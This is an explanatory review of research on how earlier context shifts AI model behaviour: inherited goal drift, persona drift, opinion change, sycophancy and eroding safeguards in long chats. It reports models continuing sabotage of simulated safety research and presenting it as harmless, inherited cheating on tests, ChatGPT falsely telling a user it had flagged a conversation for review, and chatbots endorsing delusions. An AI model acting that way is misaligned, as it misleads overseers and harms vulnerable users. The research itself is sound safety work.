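Newer models resist pressure much better when they start from a clean record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with profit as the goal and found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. The other models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two tested both with and without written reasoning.

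The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters and gave its record to the other models. Over those quarters, it had drifted towards cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had resisted the same pressure from a clean start, generally continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had also failed to switch back after a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 recovered.

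Some of this may be a failure to correct the inherited holdings rather than imitation. The new models inherited a fund full of the wrong shares as well as a record of bad decisions. In the harder version, they typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when the system prompt explicitly counted the existing shares as part of the money to be invested. All the models in the main test took over from the same run by GPT-4o mini, so something peculiar to that run could have affected them all.

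Another of Menon and colleagues' experiments gives clearer evidence that a model's past actions can outweigh an instruction. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then edited the system prompt so that it had asked for lower emissions from the start. The old goal no longer appeared in the instructions, but the model's earlier actions still reflected it. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched to lowering emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Messages urging the model to pursue profit may have contributed to the failures to switch, because the researchers applied pressure against whichever goal was current.

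How often a model followed the system prompt over the user didn't predict whether it would resist an inherited record. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user asked for lower emissions, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models most easily led astray by GPT-4o mini's record.

The effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, an agent sorts a hospital queue and has to put insured patients first, while messages urge it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered completely after taking over from GPT-4o mini, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, and mistakes in a queue may be easier to correct.

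### Sabotage and cheating in the record

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four Claude models on simulated safety research. None of them sabotaged the research when they started afresh. The researchers then gave each model a record of its supposed earlier reasoning and actions, written by another model, that already showed an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

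The difference between starting afresh and continuing measures carryover, though perhaps not accurately for real work. All four models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved differently because they suspected a test. However, an agent may well inherit another model's record in practice. Mythos Preview's sabotage would also be hard to spot. When it continued sabotage and the record included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

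Current models still have trouble when the context contains bad behaviour, though not always because they copy it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a software test or written a false record. To pass, a model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of the time on average, compared with 97% when nothing had gone wrong.

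The models differed widely, with 98% for Gemini 4 Argon, 84% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model fails this test if it joins in the cheating, but also if it does honest work without checking what it inherited. The same five models almost always reported misconduct when a teammate asked them to go along with it, so failing to check may be more common than joining in.

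## When does the assistant's persona drift, and what restores it?

Persona drift is a model's departure from the character and manner set by its training or instructions. Training gives most chat assistants a default character that is helpful, even-tempered and careful about claiming to have feelings. A developer can assign a different one in the system prompt.

Early work studied assigned characters. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as one requiring French or a joyful tone. They then went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question and scored the new reply with a short program, for example one that estimates how likely a text is to be French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B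 followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the system prompt was fading. In a smaller model, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost level within a reply but dropped sharply between turns. They tried to counter the drop by raising the share $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinking the other shares so the total stayed at 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge exam. Repeating the system prompt before user messages worked about as well, and better late in the conversation.

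*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, as the paper was originally titled, reports that drift and fading attention to the system prompt occurred together, but acknowledges that it did not show that one caused the other. The model also adopted its partner's instruction, which suggests that the partner's messages compete with the system prompt by giving examples of another way to write. The effect's later name, instruction drift, fits it better than persona drift. A default persona has no system prompt that could lose attention, so if it drifts too, there must be another cause.

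### A direction for the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each of them.
2. Use another model to discard answers that don't play the part.
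3. Average the internal activity over the remaining answers, which gives one long list of numbers per character.
4. Do the same for answers in the model's normal manner, and subtract the average of the characters from the result.

The difference is a direction,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{h}_i$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is the average activity for character $i$. A reply's position on this "Assistant Axis" is the projection $\langle h, v \rangle$, a single number that is high when the model's activity $h$ resembles its normal manner. A statistical search for the main way in which the characters differ found a similar direction in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards near the other.

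Pushing a model along the axis changes how it behaves. When researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant end of the axis, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push produced mystical talk about the god of the code.

The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default, but not which character it has moved towards. *Social Priors* (2026) also notes this limitation. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a scale, and does not treat it as the one true direction of the assistant persona.

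### Which conversations move the model?

Lu and colleagues then followed the models through 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another language model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI's nature. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. The conversations had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't explain the drift.

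The researchers also grouped the user messages that came before replies at either end of the axis.

| Messages before replies near the assistant end | Messages before replies far from it |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on the model's own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests for a particular author's voice |
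| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

A regression on the latest user message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

This is the opposite of what simple build-up would produce. If each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it already was, the message would predict the change well and the position poorly. Suppose instead that the position $x_t$ depends only on the latest message $u_t$:

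$$x_t = g(u_t) + \text{noise}$$

The change since the last reply then depends on two messages, the latest and the one before, so the latest alone predicts it badly. Let $r$ be the share of the variation in position that the latest message explains, and $\rho$ the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages. If the noise is independent from turn to turn, the share of the variation in the change that the latest message explains is

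$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{r(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-r\rho)}$$

With $r = 0.65$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.12, so the measured 0.10 is roughly what we would expect if the model's earlier position had no effect on its later one.

One of Lu and colleagues' examples fits this account. A user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which moved it far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but after these requests it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

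However, drift can also build up through the user's reactions to the model, and the regression attributes that effect to the user's latest message. The regression also seems to pool all four areas, so part of its success may come from differences in topic, such as between messages about grief and messages about code. Asking the model the same question after different conversation histories would be a cleaner test.

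### Drift in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho* does this with 57 real coding sessions, which 29 people donated. At chosen points, the researchers asked a temporary copy of the session a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They asked the same question after filler of the same length and turn structure. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (a plain personal preference) to 3 (a fully assistant-like answer, such as one that disclaims preferences). The drift gap is

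$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after the real session}$$

so a positive gap means that the content of the session, not its length, made the answers less assistant-like.

The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5's average score fell from 2.23 to 1.40. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drift, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 had almost none.

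Drift usually came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through the session, and then shrank slightly. Models seem to adjust their manner to the kind of conversation they are in, rather than drifting gradually over thousands of steps.

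Two other results support this. Replacing the session with an unrelated coding session, or shuffling its contents, changed the gap by less than 0.02, so the particular history hardly mattered as long as it was real work. Summarising the history (compaction) didn't reliably reset the drift either, and the gap changed by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions. If a little real work is enough to set the model's manner, a summary of that work may also be enough to maintain it.

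The size of the effect is uncertain. When Claude Sonnet 5 was tested, the average gap across all sessions was 0.165 on a scale of 0 to 3, according to the main judge. Five judges from different model families gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17, with a combined estimate of 0.04. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted most. In the comparison of 23 models, Claude also generated the session, so most of the models were responding to another model's replies.

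The same histories both helped and harmed the models' work. When asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, the four Anthropic models in this test complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. Even when they complied both times, their replies were about 4.5 to 7 times as long after the real session. The session contains many long explanations by Claude, so imitation is a plausible cause. Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect when the request specified the exact output, such as one word or a given line of data.

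When models continued the coding with tools, however, real history made their next tool call more like the one in the original session than an equally long extract from another session on an unrelated task did. For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.32 on the researchers' score when the next step was the same kind of work as the recent history, and 0.02 when it wasn't. This looks like retention, since the history contained the file names and error messages that the next step needed. The evidence is modest, because the gain is statistically significant for only one of three models if replies without a usable tool call count as failures.

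### Is a change of manner a safety problem?

Most of the change in *ContextEcho* was not dangerous. For example, a coding assistant might say it likes Python, an opinion a programmer might find useful. In six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user and 0.61 for questions about the model as a coder, but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" Factual questions showed no gap in 21 of 22 models. Broken formatting, however, matters to a developer whose software has to read the output.

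Moving far from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis is more worrying, because models there comply with harmful requests more often. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 short conversations with Qwen by having it play a role and answer a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. Across the models, the correlation between the first reply's distance from the assistant end and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained about 15 to 27% of the variation. Replies at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. Leaving the default persona seems to make such answers possible but not inevitable. The role also mattered. Angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

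Those conversations began with an assigned role, so they don't show what gradual drift does. Lu and colleagues' case studies come closer. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama. It answered cautiously at first, later claimed a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from other people. The researchers chose these cases, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. (The next section covers delusions.)

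Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near their default, while *ContextEcho* found that real coding sessions changed their manner. These findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues tracked internal activity while the model wrote code, whereas *ContextEcho* scored its answers to personal questions afterwards. A model could stay near its default while it codes and still speak more freely when someone asks about its tastes.

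The two measures can move in opposite directions. *ContextEcho* describes an experiment that pushed Qwen 3 32B's internal activity back towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers didn't become more assistant-like, and their average score fell by 0.24. The experiment changed activity at only one layer, so other settings might work, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's position on the axis as proof of how it will behave.

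### When models talk to each other

Two models talking to each other may keep reinforcing each other's habits, with no human user to change the subject or log off. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth.

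Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics to see whether other models also have habitual endpoints. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. When copies of the same model debated each other, replies from different models started in a shared region of this numerical space, then moved apart until each model ended in its own region. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

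They then paired different models. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the points where models $A$ and $B$ end up when each debates a copy of itself, and $m_A$ the point where $A$ ends up after debating $B$. The pull of $B$ on $A$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means that $A$ didn't move towards $B$'s usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the whole way in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, averaging 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, though the results list only one partner for it.

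Chance inflates this score. If $A$'s debate with its copy happened to end somewhere unusual, its next debate would probably end closer to its average, and on average the formula would count this as movement towards $B$. Rerunning each model against its own copy and scoring the result the same way would show how large this effect is. The evidence from style is easier to interpret, and it shows that models picked up their partners' manner, much as in the 2024 experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with their own copies.

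Twenty turns are too few to show whether a conversation would stay where it ended, and Ko and Geiping cautiously call the regions "attractor-like". When different models debated each other, they ended 24% closer together on average than when each debated a copy of itself, but one pair ended slightly further apart, and Grok 4.1 kept its strong opinions throughout.

### Directions that change their meaning

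The Assistant Axis is a fixed direction that researchers calculate from answers to single questions. When they use it at turn 15 of a conversation, they assume that it still means the same thing. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail for another concept, factuality.

They trained a classifier to tell true from false answers using the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The questions were simple, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A classifier might learn only which answer the model was expected to give, so the training data also included questions asked after an announcement that it was "opposite day". For a set of questions, the researchers calculated

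$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^+$ the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the false one. A positive margin means that the direction separates true from false correctly, and a negative margin means that it has them the wrong way round.

They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Gemma hadn't written the conversation, so reading it was enough to cause these changes.

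In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even those about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the internal activity adapts to the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a lasting change in what it believes.

They also found that pushing a model along a direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, but anyone using it to monitor the persona would need to check it on late turns as well as on opening questions. Otherwise, a low reading late in a conversation could mean that the persona has changed, that the direction no longer measures it well, or both.

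### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues use the axis to limit drift as well as to measure it. Their method, activation capping, changes the internal activity $h$ as the model processes each token:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the model is at 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves the model up to 5. Unlike a constant push, capping acts only when the model falls below the limit.

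The researchers set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a persona to get round its safeguards. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence hardly fell, and a few rose.

In replays of the case studies with capping, Llama recognised the user's distress and Qwen encouraged contact with other people. The capped models handled the original user messages better, but because the replays reused those messages, they don't show how whole conversations would have gone.

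Capping might also weaken creative writing, which none of the four tests covers. Requests for a particular voice are among those that move a model away from the assistant end, so capping might make a wedding toast less warm and personal without lowering any score. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have. Lu and colleagues tested it only on open models that didn't write out their reasoning, and none was among the strongest of its time.

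### Reminders

A reminder in the conversation needs no such access. *ContextEcho* inserts a single exchange of about 78 tokens, called an anchor (unrelated to the ANCHOR benchmark for companions). The exchange tells the model that it is an AI with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about its relationship with the user, then shows it how to answer a request with a bare command. The paper compares this anchor with placebos that have the same structure but a different topic, such as converting units. The table gives Claude Sonnet 5's average scores over ten sessions.

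| Inserted text | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

Any short, orderly exchange helped somewhat, and the anchor's text added about 0.9 points to that. But the test question about the model's favourite language comes just after the anchor's reminder that the model has no preferences. A high score therefore shows that the model followed a recent instruction, not that its original persona has returned. The anchor also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted.

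For strict output formats that the anchor didn't demonstrate, the placebo worked as well as the anchor. Sonnet 5 met the format 82% of the time with no insertion, 90% with the anchor and 89% with the placebo, which was a set of unit conversions. A developer who only wants correct formatting may therefore not need to mention identity. Both gains had mostly disappeared a hundred messages later, although the anchor's effect on personal questions lasted.

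In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared reminders that differed in timing and content. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, judge models rated the student's symptoms after every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the rating had moved too far from its starting point. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply.

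| Reminder | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona" | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona" | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the persona | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
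| Instructions about specific behaviours | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model only after drift appeared was not reliably better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. By the time the rating triggers a reminder, the model has already drifted. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than a general reminder, perhaps because it puts the details next to the reply.

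The most effective reminders came from a separate model that read the latest messages and the student's ratings on 18 symptoms, then wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. For example, a reminder could tell the student to seem more distracted. The final score was the sum of the same 18 ratings, so the reminders could target the score directly, and the 87% probably overstates how much more convincing the student became. Leins and colleagues also didn't try these reminders on a fixed schedule, which would have separated the effect of their content from that of their timing.

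The student persona is also harder to maintain than the default assistant, because the model's training works against it. Part of the decline may come from the conversation itself, since a student has fewer chances to mention losing homework or losing focus in class as a friendly chat winds down. Rating real students' conversations in the same way would show how much of the fall from 27.5 to 7.6 is drift.

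## Do opinions, agreement and safeguards change as a conversation grows?

Earlier turns can change the opinions a model gives, how readily it agrees with the user and how well it keeps to its safety training, as well as its manner. Suppose the user from the debugging session asks whether she was wrong to skip her sister's rehearsal dinner to finish the website. After helping her all day, a model might be more likely to take her side than it would be in a new chat.

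### Opinions after arguing and after reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something else to do, and then asked the question again. They recorded stated beliefs, such as whether a model supports or opposes a policy, and behaviour, meaning actions that imply a position. For example, a model might say it supports veganism, or it might pick a vegan restaurant when booking a meal. Another model judged which position each action implied.

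In one set of experiments, a second model tried to change the first one's mind over ten rounds. Either the two debated, or the second used a fixed technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 risky requests that one model had refused and the other had accepted. In the other set, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched the same topics on the web, and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often models changed their stated belief, then how often they changed their behaviour.

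| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55%, 41% | 73%, 43% | 14%, 10% | 2%, 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25%, 40% | 27%, 38% | 18%, 18% | 11%, 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44%, 24% | 38%, 25% | 12%, 9% | 10%, 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24%, 18% | 24%, 19% | 7%, 16% | 5%, 11% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27%, 23% | 11%, 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13%, 26% | 10%, 24% |

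Persuasion seems to change models' opinions much more than reading does, but the two were tested on different questions, and models' views are probably easier to shift on requests they already disagree about. GPT-5 may also have become more cautious in some cases. Claude often refused the risky requests, and Geng and colleagues note that this made it more likely to persuade its partner that they were harmful. The comparison between reading and research is fairer because both used the same questions. The research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, which may explain why its stated beliefs changed less.

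"Belief" in these experiments means only what a model says or does, and Geng and colleagues leave its internal state to future work. What a model says and what it does don't always change together. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 2% of its answers but 10% of its actions. During persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. These results are hard to describe as a change in a single belief. After a debate, the history also contains the model's own arguments for the side it had to take, so a new answer may just continue those arguments.

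Some answers would have changed by chance, and asking each question twice with nothing in between would show how many. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number that reading has an effect. The models' stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the text they read, including when the text was progressive. Random changes would have made the models look more conservative whatever they read, because most of their answers were progressive to begin with.

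To find out which part of a text mattered, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers when nothing was hidden, and 83 to 90% when between 10 and 200 of those sentences were hidden. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. But Grok also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to be enough to change Grok's answers, at least on the ten questions in this test.

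A good argument should sometimes change a model's answer. A change is a problem when the user doesn't know about it, or when its cause has nothing to do with the question.

### Agreement with a familiar user

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. Each student had one continuous conversation, with 90 requests on average.

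The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile, a short description of the student that a model had extracted from the conversation.

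| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Giving the models the same instruction with the full conversation would separate the instruction's effect from the profile's. The changes in the table are also estimates for students who were neither men nor liberal. There were only eight of these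 students, although the changes for the other groups didn't differ reliably from theirs.

Sycophantic replies also increased when the researchers filled the context with unrelated chats of the same length that contained no information about the user. They rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Jain suggests in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, MIT EECS's own account of the study, that length may sometimes matter more than content. But the unrelated chats repeatedly showed an assistant helpfully doing what someone asked, and the models could have followed that example. Llama's figures also need caution because the researchers excluded the cases where it produced nonsense, which were 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the students' conversations.

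Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini mirrored students' politics more closely when they could infer the students' views accurately. Each model explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversation. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the conversation made no reliable difference by itself, but ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model could infer the student's views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them at all.

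This makes sense, since a model can't mirror views it has no evidence of. But the same students judged both the accuracy of the inference and the closeness of the explanations. Students who rate everything generously would help produce the same pattern, and the analysis doesn't fully adjust for this.

### When the user keeps suggesting alternatives

A user can also put pressure on an answer without arguing, by asking about other possibilities, as patients often do when they worry about a diagnosis. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns multiple-choice medical questions into conversations of this kind. The model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. At each later turn, the user proposes another wrong answer and asks whether the model will keep its answer or switch. The model succeeds only if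 it keeps the right answer to the end.

On questions from the American medical licensing exam, 17 models averaged 57% when they saw all the options at once and 41% when the options came one at a time. Guo and colleagues call this difference the "conversation tax". GPT-5.2, the strongest model, dropped only from 90.5% to 89.8%.

Three models from the Qwen 3 family account for much of the average loss. They have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, yet all three ended at about 6%, so the cause is probably something about the format. Without them, the average falls by 7.5 points instead of 16.4.

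Part of the remaining loss may arise because the model has to be right several times in a row. If it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly each time, its chance of being right three times in a row is $0.9^3$, or 73%, even if it remembers nothing between turns. Asking the same pairs of options in separate chats would show how much the conversation adds to the loss.

A harder version of the test removed the right answer, so the model had to keep answering "none of the above". GPT-5.2 did so to the end on 69.5% of the licensing questions but only 49% of a set of difficult real cases. Guo and colleagues report that conversation reduces this kind of abstention more than it reduces accuracy. The size of that difference is doubtful, because their baseline figures for abstention are identical to those for accuracy in all 17 models. The drops in abstention therefore seem to compare two different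 abilities.

Their last test is more informative, because testing only wrong suggestions would reward a model that never changed its answer. After the model had correctly rejected one wrong answer, the user suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. On the difficult cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 93% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the right answer 94% of the time, but also accepted a wrong one 53% of the time.

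### Safeguards in real users' long chats

The same yielding is more dangerous when a user is in distress. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened. A model that has just refused, however, is more likely to refuse again.

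One of the best-documented long conversations is between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). For about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. He stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript of more than a million words in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

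When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it repeatedly told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it had no way to do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company could have detected at least some of the problem.

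One transcript can't show that length caused the failure, because ChatGPT might make the same false promise in a new chat. Moore and other researchers have tested the effect of length by replaying real conversations to newer models, using transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes how the researchers collected such transcripts from volunteers, some of whom had already shared their stories with journalists. The transcripts therefore can't show how common these experiences are.

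*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 conversation extracts of up to 20 messages. The model under test replied to each user message, with the original transcript as context rather than its own earlier replies, and a judge model checked each reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised this rate to 41.1%.

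The original chatbot's bad replies are part of those extra messages, so the new model might just be imitating them. After Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the same behaviour appeared in the earlier replies, every 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and claims of a relationship with the user by about 6, and lowered attempts to discourage harm by about 4. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on giving help with harmful acts. The adjustment doesn't separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of what the user wrote in them. A comparison with filler of the same length would do that.

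The differences between models were larger than these effects of length. On the short extracts, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. All the models did better than the original chatbots, but the comparison favours them because the researchers chose extracts in which the original had behaved badly. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, also did better when it answered the same messages again, showing delusional behaviour in 50% of replies instead of 86%. ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which were missing from the new test, may also have made the original replies worse.

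### Safeguards with simulated users

Unlike the users in a replay, simulated users can react to a new answer, but a language model generates their reactions. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) built such users from the posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. GPT-5 nano imitated the style of five of a person's posts in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts about delusions.

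Scores rose by about 0.02 per turn in these conversations, but stayed level or fell when the simulated users came from communities about subjects such as cooking. The rise can't have been steady, because the average score was already about 0.74, and adding 0.02 per turn for 34 turns would take it past the maximum of 1. The classifier may also respond partly to the topic. More importantly, a model that imitates five troubled posts might become more extreme with any partner. Pairing the same simulated users with a fixed set of neutral replies would show how much of the rise the assistant causes.

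The assistant had some influence, because changing its prompt reversed the trend. When Shimgekar and colleagues told the assistant the score of the user's latest message at every turn, it became more cautious and scores fell by about 0.02 per turn.

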